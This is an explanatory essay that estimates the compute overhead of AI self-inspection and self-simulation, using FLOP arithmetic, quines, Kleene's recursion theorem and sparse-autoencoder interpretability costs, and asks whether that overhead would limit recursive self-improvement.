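# The compute cost of self-reflection in AI systems, and whether it would limit recursive self-improvement

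## What self-reflection costs, and how compute is counted

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. People have argued since the 1960s about whether such a process would accelerate, settle into steady growth or slow to a stop. Most of the argument is about how hard each further improvement is to find. But a system that improves itself also has to use compute to examine itself, make a change and check the result, and it cannot use that compute for other work. If a system must study itself to improve, does the compute this takes cancel out the gain?

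Compute is the amount of calculation used, and engineers count it in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Overhead is the compute used to examine, change and check the system rather than to do its other work.

### The parts of a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each token that might come next. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, and in each layer the network multiplies the incoming numbers by permanently stored ones called weights, or parameters. The weights determine what the network does. The numbers passing through the layers are called activations. They exist only while the network processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. The network's design is called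 its architecture, and it consists of the layers, their sizes and how they connect.

Training sets a network's weights. A training program feeds the network trillions of tokens of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained network without changing its weights. To turn a model into an agent, programmers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary code, prompts and tools that let the model do things like run a program and read the output.

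Self-inspection is a system's examination of its own weights, activations or code. Self-reflection also includes the system's reasoning about its own answers, methods and design. An engineer can read the scaffold and the code that carries out the network's arithmetic, but nobody wrote the weights, and nobody can tell what the network will do by reading a list of a trillion numbers.

### Two pictures of self-improvement

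The older picture is of a mind that reads and rewrites its own source code. It grew out of an argument by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, puts this passage first in a chronological collection of some thirty publications. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that Good's argument concerns feedback in technological development and does not require one program that rewrites its own code.

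In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a single program designed from the start for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He based his case on a contrast with human culture, where knowledge has accumulated faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains that make the discoveries have stayed about the same. He calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the improver. Yudkowsky also expected a machine to have an advantage in examining itself. People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, whereas a program could have access to its own code and to a trace of its own execution.

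He expected a young seed AI to understand only small parts of itself and its programmers to do nearly all the useful work. While its search for improvements was no cleverer than a classical search tree, adding computing power would be "an exponential investment for a linear improvement", an early statement of the worry that compute might be the limit. Others doubted that self-improvement could work at all. It was already on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding meeting of AI research, but by the time Hall published *Self-improving AI* (2007), attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed for half a century. The belief that such a system was possible had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

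AI systems now help build their successors. According to *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged that May. On a standing test in which a model must speed up a small training program without breaking it, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also had a group of agents work on the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of compute. People still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and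 the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic observes that carrying out such work now takes almost no human time, though it still requires compute.

Claude edits training code, runs the experiment and checks the score, much as its human colleagues do. No system in this account examines its own internal workings. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen argues that this is a different process from the one Yudkowsky had in mind. He argues that current systems have no special insight into their own opaque workings, and that automated research may consist mostly of curating data, tuning settings and improving training exercises. A model might identify its working memory as too small for research but be unable to work out how to enlarge it. Lermen expects this kind of research to produce slower feedback than direct self-modification,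 but still to speed up AI development a great deal. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes nearly the same distinction between "easy" self-improvement, where AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI, and a "hard" kind, where an AI produces a more efficient version of itself with its memories and goals intact.

A seed AI with legible source code would use compute mainly for reading and reasoning. But a network that cannot interpret its own weights has to make a change and measure the outcome to learn what the change does, so most of its compute goes to training and testing.

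### One term, several meanings

Both processes are called "recursive self-improvement", and people also disagree about how strong the feedback has to be. In a short note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that people agree only on the core idea that a model's capabilities feed back into the improvement of models. Some people use the term for any such feedback, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for a fully autonomous process. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, for a system that designs and develops its own successor, but not consistently. In Cunningham's collection, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of that kind from a "prosaic" one, in which a laboratory's productivity merely compounds.

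The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with co-authors (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), instead examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This depends on the strength of the whole loop, which their economic model is built to assess. A definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is more useful for counting the compute used in a single turn of the loop. Under that definition, a system achieves "recursive gain" if it helps to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or which gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. If work is measured in compute, the total should include overhead, so a successor that finds improvements faster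 but needs much more compute to examine and check itself may show no gain.

### Counting FLOP

Almost all of a network's arithmetic is multiplying activations by weights and adding up the products. A dense model uses all its weights on every token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP to process a token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this estimate and the corresponding one for training.

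Training costs three times as much per token. The network first runs forwards, at 2N. The training program then works backwards from the error, and at each layer it has to calculate two things: how the error would change with each weight, which is what it needs for the nudge, and how the error would change with each incoming activation, which it needs in order to carry on to the layer before. Each calculation is about as large as the forward run. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text it is

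training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an engineering guide written at Google DeepMind, derives the same rule from the shapes of the tables of weights. It also shows that the rule becomes inaccurate for long texts because it leaves out attention, the operation in which the network relates each token to the other tokens in view. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. In a typical design about 8,000 numbers wide, it takes as much compute as everything else combined once the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. A model that relates each token only to earlier ones needs half of those comparisons. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-writing model, counts only that half, which would roughly double the length at which attention matches everything else. An agent that keeps a very long record of its own work in view may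 therefore need well over 2N operations per token.

FLOP counts also leave out memory. Working backwards requires the activations from the forward run. In an example from the same DeepMind guide, saving every intermediate value would take about 84 terabytes for a network with 64 layers that trains on 4 million tokens at a time. Engineers therefore save a fraction of these values and recalculate the rest, which uses less memory but more compute.

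### An illustrative model

A single example makes the costs of different steps comparable. Take a dense model with N = 1 trillion weights and D = 20 trillion training tokens. Then:

- training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP;
- processing one token takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP;
- the weights fill 2 terabytes, at two bytes each.

This illustration uses round numbers and does not describe a real system. Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" architecture, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, leaving most of the weights unused for that token. They need much less compute to train and run than a dense model of equal size. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a model with 1 trillion weights, as many as in the illustration, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule (counting only active weights) puts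 its main training run at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the illustrative figure. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights and 49 billion active, on more than 32 trillion tokens, which comes to more than 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule.

Storage shrinks by less than compute, because the idle weights still take up space. The 2026 model *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token, about a tenth of what the illustrative model uses. Even in a four-bit format, which takes half a byte per weight, its weights fill roughly one and a half terabytes. Although running a system takes compute only for its active weights, examining the whole system involves every weight.

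In the illustrative figures, one training run uses as much compute as processing 60 trillion tokens. An agent that reasoned about its own design for 10 million tokens would use 2 × 10^19 FLOP, one six-millionth of the training run. Many agents together, however, could use as much compute as training. Lermen notes that OpenAI has projected hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. If 100,000 copies of the illustrative model each processed 600 million tokens, they would use the same compute as the training run.

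### One improvement cycle

An improvement cycle runs from finding a change to having a better system that can look for the next change. It has up to six steps.

1. Describe. The system needs some account of what it is. For the illustrative model, a complete copy of the weights takes 2 terabytes.
2. Inspect. The system looks for the source of a weakness in its weights, activations or code. Merely producing the activations to look at costs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, and the analysis comes on top.
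3. Change. Overwriting every weight takes on the order of 10^12 operations, which is negligible. Knowing what to write is the expensive part.
4. Retrain. A new architecture may need training from scratch, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for a successor of the same size.
5. Test. Running the changed system on a billion tokens of test material costs 2 × 10^21 FLOP, one sixty-thousandth of the training run.
6. Decide. The system, or the people in charge of it, keeps the change or throws it away.

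Some cycles skip some of these steps. For example, improving a prompt in the scaffold requires no retraining, and a laboratory can change its training data without inspecting the model's weights.

The current size of these compute overheads matters less for recursive self-improvement than how they change from one cycle to the next. A fixed-share overhead takes the same fraction of the compute budget however large the system becomes. If that fraction is a fifth, the system works as though its budget were a fifth smaller in every cycle, which slows the process but gives no reason for it to stop. How much it slows depends on what each cycle yields, which takes a growth model to work out. A growing overhead takes a larger fraction as the system grows. If the fraction starts at 1% and doubles whenever the system doubles in size, it reaches 64% after six doublings, and after the seventh the overhead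 would need 128% of the budget.

Self-inspection can use more compute without becoming a growing overhead in this sense, since the budget may rise as well. The illustrative model has 20 training tokens for each weight. If its successors keep that ratio, doubling the weights also doubles the tokens, so training compute goes up fourfold. A method of self-inspection that performs one operation on each weight then needs twice the compute, so its share of the training budget halves. A method that performs an operation on every pair of weights needs 10^24 operations, a little under 1% of the training run, and stays at that share as the model grows. A method that performs an operation on every combination of three weights needs 10^36, about eight billion times the training run, and that multiple doubles each time the model doubles. If the budget cannot grow because the hardware is fixed, even one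 operation per weight takes a rising share as models grow, but the share starts so low that it would take a very long time to become noticeable.

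## Holding and running a complete model of oneself

Copying a model's weights takes no arithmetic, but a copy alone doesn't give the model self-knowledge. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects reasons to think that complete self-knowledge might be impossible however much compute a system has.

He argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record the model's predictions. Adding a disk does not help, because the disk becomes part of the system and the model has to cover it too. The model must also contain a model of itself, which must contain another, without end. *Undecidability everywhere?* gives another version of this regress, in which predicting oneself completely requires predicting oneself doing so, and so on. The philosopher Karl Popper named the puzzle after Tristram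 Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who needs a year to write down the first day of his life.

Yampolskiy also argues that thinking may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method gives its result faster than going through it step by step. If so, an agent cannot predict what it will think without thinking it. His other argument is that a system may become harder to understand faster than it becomes more intelligent. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a growing system might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself. A system that could analyse itself completely at the start would then lose that ability as it improved. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. It would impose a severe and growing overhead.

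### Programs that contain their own description

The regress looks unanswerable until one sees a program that avoids it. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give this one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name `s`. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break, `%%` stands for an ordinary percent sign, and `%r` marks the one gap, where the template's own text belongs. Because of this gap, the template does not have to contain itself.

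The second line fills the gap with `s`, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The output is `s = `, the quoted template, a line break and `print(s%s)`, which matches the program character for character. The program avoids the regress because it uses the same text in two ways, as instructions for what to print and as something to print.

This makes the program longer. Of its 36 characters, counting the line break, 19 are the template, which describes the other 17. Any further code would have to appear twice, once as working code and once in the template, so a quine that also performs a useful task is about twice as long as a program that performs only that task.

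The mathematician John von Neumann found the same arrangement in the 1940s, before anyone knew the role of DNA in heredity. He wanted to know how a machine could build another as complicated as itself, since machines ordinarily make things simpler than themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his solution. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever machine a tape describes; a copier, which duplicates a tape without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the other two. The tape describes these three parts but not itself. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, then has the constructor build a new machine from the description, and finally attaches a copy of the tape to the new machine. It then has everything its parent had, so it can reproduce in the same way.

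Von Neumann's design also allows for inherited change. If the machine has a fourth part that does some other job, and the tape describes that part, then a change to its description shows up in the offspring and all its descendants. But a change to the description of the copier may leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

Quines and self-building machines might still be clever special cases. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that they are not. His second recursion theorem, as Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states it in programming terms, covers any program p that takes two inputs, the first of them a program text. For every such p there is a program p\* that needs only the second input, d, and behaves as p would if its first input were the text of p\*:

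p\*(d) = p(p\*, d).

The proof builds p\* from a specialiser, a routine tool that takes a two-input program and a value and returns a one-input program with that value filled in. The notation spec(a, b) means the result of filling b into a.

1. Given p, write a program r with r(q, d) = p(spec(q, q), d). It fills the text q into q itself, and then runs p on the result.
2. Let p\* be spec(r, r), the program r with its own text filled in.
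3. Then p\*(d) = r(r, d) = p(spec(r, r), d) = p(p\*, d).

Since p can be any program, p\* can do anything with its own text that a program can do with a text, such as print it, count its instructions, look for slow passages or run it. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains that a programmer may write as though the program's full text were already available, and the theorem guarantees that a real program exists that behaves the same way.

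Jones also examined how much memory p\* uses and how many steps it takes to build. The finished p\* contains the working part of p, the specialiser, and a quoted copy of r, which contains the first two again. The repeated parts can share storage, so p\* may take less memory than its written length suggests. In a small language with suitable data structures, building p\* takes a constant number of steps. In another language, where programs have to scan texts one symbol at a time, the program took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to assemble its own text before starting its task, even for a small p.

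For the illustrative model, a complete second copy would raise storage from 2 terabytes to 4. A second copy doubles storage whatever the model's size, so the overhead is a fixed share. An ordinary computer can avoid this overhead because it already stores programs and weights as data. A system with permission to read those files can get its full description by reading them.

The memory argument is partly correct. A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states, and a part of it with fewer bits has too few states to represent them all, so no system can hold an exact, current record of every bit in itself. But a system trying to improve its design has little use for such a record. Its code and weights stay fixed while it runs, and the changes are mostly to its activations and notes. The extra disk adds little to what the system has to record about itself, because if the disk holds a copy of the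 weights, the sentence "the disk holds a copy of the weights" describes it completely.

### Networks that output their own weights

Chang and Lipson asked whether a neural network could store a description of itself in its own weights. A network can't output all its weights at once, because it has far more weights than outputs. A last layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, for example, has 1,000 weights but produces only ten numbers. Chang and Lipson therefore built a network that outputs one weight at a time. The input specifies a weight, and the output is the network's estimate of its value. The network had 20,100 weights.

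Ordinary training reduced the average error per weight only from 0.067 to 0.040. Alternating training with what the researchers call regeneration, in which they replaced all the weights with the network's own estimates of them, reduced it to 0.0065. Regeneration without training in between quickly produced a network whose weights were all zero, which copies itself perfectly but does nothing else.

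They then trained a slightly larger network both to reproduce its own weights and to recognise handwritten digits. It got 90.41% of the digits right, against 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits, so its error rate was more than two and a half times as high. As training went on, the network also got worse at reproducing its weights, because the training procedure favoured the digit task.

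*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) objects that such networks are not truly self-replicating, since the machinery that trains and copies them lies outside the network. The reading method matters more for compute, because one full read-out needs a separate run of the network for every weight. With N weights and about 2N FLOP per run, a read-out takes about 2N² FLOP. That is negligible for 20,100 weights, but for the illustrative model it is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or one sixtieth of its training run. Copying the file gives an exact result and takes no FLOP. The experiment dates from 2018 and was done at a tiny scale, but it suggests that weights are a poor place to store a description of the weights.

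### The price of running the description

A system that has its own source code still has to compute what that code will do. The most direct way is to run it, and running it for T steps generally takes at least about T steps. Simulation may add a slowdown, because the simulating machine has to look up and decode each instruction and keep track of the simulated memory.

Alan Turing's original universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape, was very inefficient because it had to travel back and forth along the tape between the program and the data. Jones notes that in the worst case, each step took time proportional to the size of the whole data area. Frederick Hennie and Richard Stearns proved in 1966 that a machine with two tapes can simulate T steps of any machine with more tapes in about T × log T steps, up to a constant factor that depends on the simulated machine. For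 a trillion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 40, and doubling it would take a run a trillion times longer, so the growth in overhead is negligible in practice. Jones reports that in languages with more convenient memory access, the slowdown is a constant factor.

Slowdowns multiply when simulations contain simulations. If each level runs ten times slower than the level that hosts it, one step of the third nested simulation takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 steps of the real machine. Jones describes an accidental case, in which a program computed the factorial of n (1 × 2 × … × n) by running its own text through an interpreter, a program that carries out other programs. Each round started an interpreter inside the previous one, so the running time grew exponentially with n when it should have grown in proportion to n.

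The same arithmetic shows that the simulation doesn't need an infinite stack of models. If the real machine runs for a million steps at the same tenfold slowdown, the first simulated level gets 100,000 steps, the second 10,000, and the sixth only one, so there is no seventh level. The simulation falls further behind the longer it runs and never reaches the present, like Tristram Shandy writing his autobiography.

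Programmers can often avoid the multiplication. In the factorial case, Jones and his colleagues changed the language so that the interpreter already running handled each new request directly. The running time became proportional to n again, but every program then ran more slowly because it had to be interpreted. A technique called partial evaluation goes further and translates the interpreted program into one that runs directly. For a simple language, this can provably remove the entire slowdown, and programmers have achieved it in practice.

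The compute a neural network needs to simulate itself depends on the level at which it does so. A second copy of the illustrative model runs as fast as the first and uses the same 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. If the model instead worked through its own arithmetic in writing, with only one token for each multiplication or addition, it would have to write 2 × 10^12 tokens to predict a single token of its own output. That would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used in its training run. A model can therefore predict its answer to a question with far less compute by putting the question to a copy.

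### Why there is no general shortcut

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows that no method can predict every program's outcome without running the program. He adapts a proof technique that Hartmanis and Stearns introduced in 1965. The proof sets a time limit T and counts any program that has not answered yes or no by then as having answered no. Suppose a predictor could give the right answer for every program within the limit, with a few steps to spare. One could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and gives the opposite answer. That program would finish in time and make the prediction wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is always right. So any fully general predictor must sometimes take longer than T. Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself.

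Yampolskiy's point about irreducibility is therefore right, at least for a method that has to work every time. But the result is modest, because it doesn't rule out predicting most decisions, or a particular kind of decision, with little computation. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe at length before ordering the same dish as always, and his wife always knew what he would order. The bound is also almost the only limit that the argument establishes. As *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out, the theorem behind it rules out predicting a program of n² steps in significantly fewer than n² steps, but nothing prevents a different agent with slightly more computing power from making the prediction.

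*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* also shows that every universal predictor is too slow to make certain predictions about itself, including predictions of its own highly time-efficient actions. This is unsurprising, because a predictor has no quicker route to a result when the system already takes the quickest one. If the system wastes steps, a shortcut exists, and finding it is a way to improve the system.

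Because of irreducibility, a system may have to run a changed version of itself to learn how that version behaves. This adds compute to an improvement cycle, but only as much as an ordinary test requires.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues combine self-description with self-simulation. They start with a program that simulates any given program for at most T steps. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program whose behaviour amounts to simulating itself for at most T steps. The limit is needed because their version of the theorem applies only to procedures that always finish, and an unlimited simulation might not. They then add an evaluator, which judges the record of the simulated run, and a modifier, which uses that judgement to rewrite the source code. The resulting program reads its own source code, simulates itself, and outputs a successor that can do the same.

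Two of their theorems concern what such a program can change. One shows that it can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications, including rewrites of the parts that do the modifying. In the proof, the program counts through all possible texts in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts everything, until it reaches the target. For a target of only 1,000 bits, that could take about 10^301 steps. The theorem does not establish how much computation it would take to find a good program.

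Conversely, the other theorem shows that a finite program that can work out and carry out any edit to any part of itself, with no outside source for its own text, must contain a description of its working part and an interpreter that can expand the description. The paper also shows that, with a suitable evaluator and modifier, the construction is equivalent to the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

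Their larger claim is a conjecture that there is an "introspection threshold", by analogy with von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only produce simpler machines. They suggest that a system can keep up recursive self-modification only if it starts with this ability to simulate and rewrite itself. Below the threshold, they expect errors to build up and performance to level off. They have no single measure of how close a system is to the threshold, and they leave open whether the transition is sharp or gradual. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee improvement, which also depends on how well the evaluator and the modifier work.

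One view is that present language models do not hold and run a complete model of themselves because of how they are built. A model has no demonstrated access to its own weights, which are far too numerous to fit in its context window, and agents that rewrite their own scaffold do not change the model inside it. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry out an open-ended simulation. Writing out a chain of reasoning lets the model loop, but over its own words rather than the workings of its weights. When a model reports that it is uncertain, it may only be repeating how people write about uncertainty. Experiments on whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves have had mixed results.

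A computer can copy 2 terabytes of stored weights exactly, because each weight is a short string of bits. Zhang and colleagues argue that any description of the weights can only be approximate, because weights are numbers and not symbols, and that the errors will compound from one round to the next. This is true of Chang and Lipson's network, which had to estimate its weights, but not of a system that can copy them from a file. An agent that can run programs on the file also doesn't need to take in all its weights at once. Zhang and colleagues would answer that such an agent is not fully autonomous, because it depends on its surroundings for its self-description. That may be true, but it is a separate question from how much compute the agent needs.

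Their evidence for the threshold is also weak. They cite loops in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, and which stop helping after a few rounds. But they acknowledge that improvement may level off for another reason, which is that models lose variety when they train on the output of earlier models. That would affect even a system with a perfect self-model. Claude got better at speeding up training code without a complete model of itself. People still choose its problems, so this does not refute a conjecture about full autonomy, but it shows that a good deal of improvement happens before a system reaches the proposed threshold.

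### What rewriting oneself cannot add

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks which questions a self-modifying agent could answer with unlimited time and memory. The agent may change everything about itself, including the procedure that proposes changes. Lu treats all of this as data, so one fixed machine can simulate the agent through every rewrite and then run the final version. Given the same outside information, the fixed machine could therefore settle any class of yes-or-no questions that the whole process reliably settles.

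Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program, whether it will ever stop. One consequence of Lu's theorem is that an agent that starts as an ordinary program cannot rewrite itself into one that solves this problem, however many revisions it makes. A finite file of training data does not change this, because the file could have been part of the program from the start. The agent can come close by answering "does not stop" for every program and changing its answer if it sees the program stop. Each answer then changes at most once and is eventually right, but while an answer is still "does not stop", there is no guarantee that it will stay that way.

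Yampolskiy sketches a more sweeping argument that no program can make itself able to solve anything new. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. Lu's theorem contains the sound part of this argument and also shows why it proves so little. The argument counts a program as able to solve a problem if it would eventually solve it, which makes a version that takes a thousand years as able as a successor that takes a minute.

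Lu gives a simple example of improvement without any gain of this kind. An agent stores the answers to more and more questions in a table and uses a slow method for the rest. The number of questions it can answer without the slow method grows without limit, but it could already have answered all of them at the start.

Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. In a closed system, "the first version after n rewrites" describes the nth version, and stating n takes only about log n bits, or ten bits for the thousandth version. But a very capable program can have a short description. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine perfect play, yet nobody can work out perfect play from them in any reasonable time. Most computation likewise calculates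 results that were already implicit in what it started from.

### Partial models

The Munchausen obstacle is the hardest of Yampolskiy's arguments to test, because he offers it as a possibility and gives no estimate beyond the squirrel. How quickly a system becomes harder to understand as it grows depends on how its parts interact. If an investigator can understand each part of a 1,000-part system separately, there are 1,000 things to study. If every pair of parts may interact, there are 499,500 pairs to study, which is laborious but feasible. Doubling the number of parts doubles the work in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second. The work grows exponentially only if the system's behaviour depends on every possible combination of parts, of which there are 2^1,000. A system that helps design its successors could favour ones whose parts it can study separately, if such designs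 perform well enough.

An improver seldom needs to understand all of itself at once. Yampolskiy mentions programs that make other programs run faster and can also be applied to their own source code. In his example, the program speeds itself up by perhaps 20% on the first application and 3% on the next. It can work through its code a passage at a time, and it stops after a few more rounds because it has run out of improvements of the kind it can make, not because it fails to understand itself. Lloyd gives the example of an operating system, which has to allocate memory and processor time to itself as well as to other programs. It needs only a few figures about its own usage to do this, not a simulation of itself.

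The main reply to the demand for a complete self-model is that, to fix a weakness, a system needs only a model that is right about that weakness and about what the fix will disturb. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider a record of the system's abilities and typical failures, which the system keeps outside the network and updates as it goes. For the illustrative model, the record might be 100,000 tokens long, and reading it would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 600 million of the training run's compute.

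They also note that a partial model leaves things out, so a change that looks good in the model may do damage in the places the model omits. Yampolskiy worries that faults too slight to notice could accumulate over many generations until they impair the system's judgement of its own successors. A complete self-description would not prevent this, because it would include the faulty code but would not by itself show that the code was faulty.

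## Reading a neural network's own weights and activations

A system could begin to study its own network by reading the weights as text. At three tokens per weight, the weights of the illustrative model would fill 3 trillion tokens. Reading them would take 3 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 5% of the training run. This leaves out attention, which adds little if the system reads a few thousand tokens at a time. The share stays the same as the model grows, provided it is trained on 20 tokens per weight. For a model with N weights, reading takes 3N × 2N = 6N² FLOP and training takes 120N².

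The system would have enough compute to read all its weights, but it would learn very little from doing so. A context window of a million tokens holds about 333,000 weights, one three-millionth of the file. The system would have nothing useful to write down about each batch before moving on to the next, because the effect of any one weight depends on billions of other weights and on the input. Understanding the weights would take more compute than reading them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, mostly begin with activations, because these contain patterns that people can recognise.

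### Splitting activations into features

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The illustrative model, with a trillion weights, would have about 130 layers and a residual stream of about 25,000 numbers. Networks seem to represent each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many of these numbers. A list of 25,000 numbers has room for far more than 25,000 directions that barely interfere with each other, so each number takes part in many concepts.

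A sparse autoencoder is a separate, shallow network that researchers train to pull these patterns apart.

1. They run the model on billions of tokens and save the residual stream at one layer.
2. An encoder converts each saved list into a much longer one, with an entry for each of perhaps a million "features". Most entries are zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the few features that are active.
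4. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt list and penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to account for each activation with as few of them as it can.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

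The researchers also used features to find and correct a fault. When they asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a network of this kind cannot do so. A feature that represents internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. This is a very small-scale example of the inspection step in an improvement cycle. It took only a few prompts once the autoencoder existed.

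### The price of a full catalogue

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. They reasoned that if a concept appears only once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder needs on the order of a billion working features before one represents that concept alone. Adding features also brought diminishing returns. About 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

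An autoencoder with a million features for one layer of the illustrative model has 50 billion weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training it on 16 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Training one for each of the 130 layers takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or half a percent of the compute used to train the model. Producing the activations adds only 3 × 10^22 FLOP, because one pass through the model yields the activations of every layer. With a billion features per layer, the autoencoders would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the model's training compute. They may need even more, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would occur only about 16 times in the training text, which may be too few for an autoencoder to learn it.

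Published compute figures are for much smaller catalogues. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the versions with about 2 and 9 billion weights. This took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-weight model, not counting the compute a larger model used to prepare some of the 9-billion-weight model's training material. Most of the autoencoders had between 16,000 and 131,000 features, and a few had a million.

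Storage was a bigger burden than one would expect from these percentages. For the 9-billion-weight model, the activations from 8 billion tokens at a single point in one layer filled about 100 tebibytes, some 6,000 times the space the model's weights take up at two bytes each. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes across the whole project because they wanted to train on the activations repeatedly with different settings. Storing them for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. The saved activations also need shuffling, so that the autoencoder doesn't learn patterns from their order. Anthropic compares scaling up this step to going from shuffling a deck of cards to shuffling warehouses full of them. A system that knew the right settings in advance could generate activations as it needed them and avoid most of the storage.

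Google DeepMind's successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), provides interpretability tools for five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights each. Building the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights. The tools have more than twenty times as many weights as the five models combined, which have about 44 billion, partly because the release includes many versions of each tool.

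Methods have come to require fewer computing resources since 2024. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training a million-feature autoencoder on a single graphics processor by storing most of its numbers less precisely. The autoencoder covered one layer of a small model, and memory still limits the number of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system trained to describe activations directly in ordinary language, which could make a fixed list of features unnecessary.

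Whether a complete catalogue would take a fixed or growing share of training compute depends on how many features larger models have. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* cites evidence that larger models need more features for the same accuracy. If the features in each layer double whenever the model's weights double, and depth and width grow in proportion, training the autoencoders on the same amount of text takes about 3.2 times as much compute. Training the model itself takes four times as much, so the catalogue's share falls. But if the autoencoders' text doubles too, the catalogue takes 6.3 times as much compute and its share rises. Rare concepts need more text, so cataloguing everything could well take a growing share of compute.

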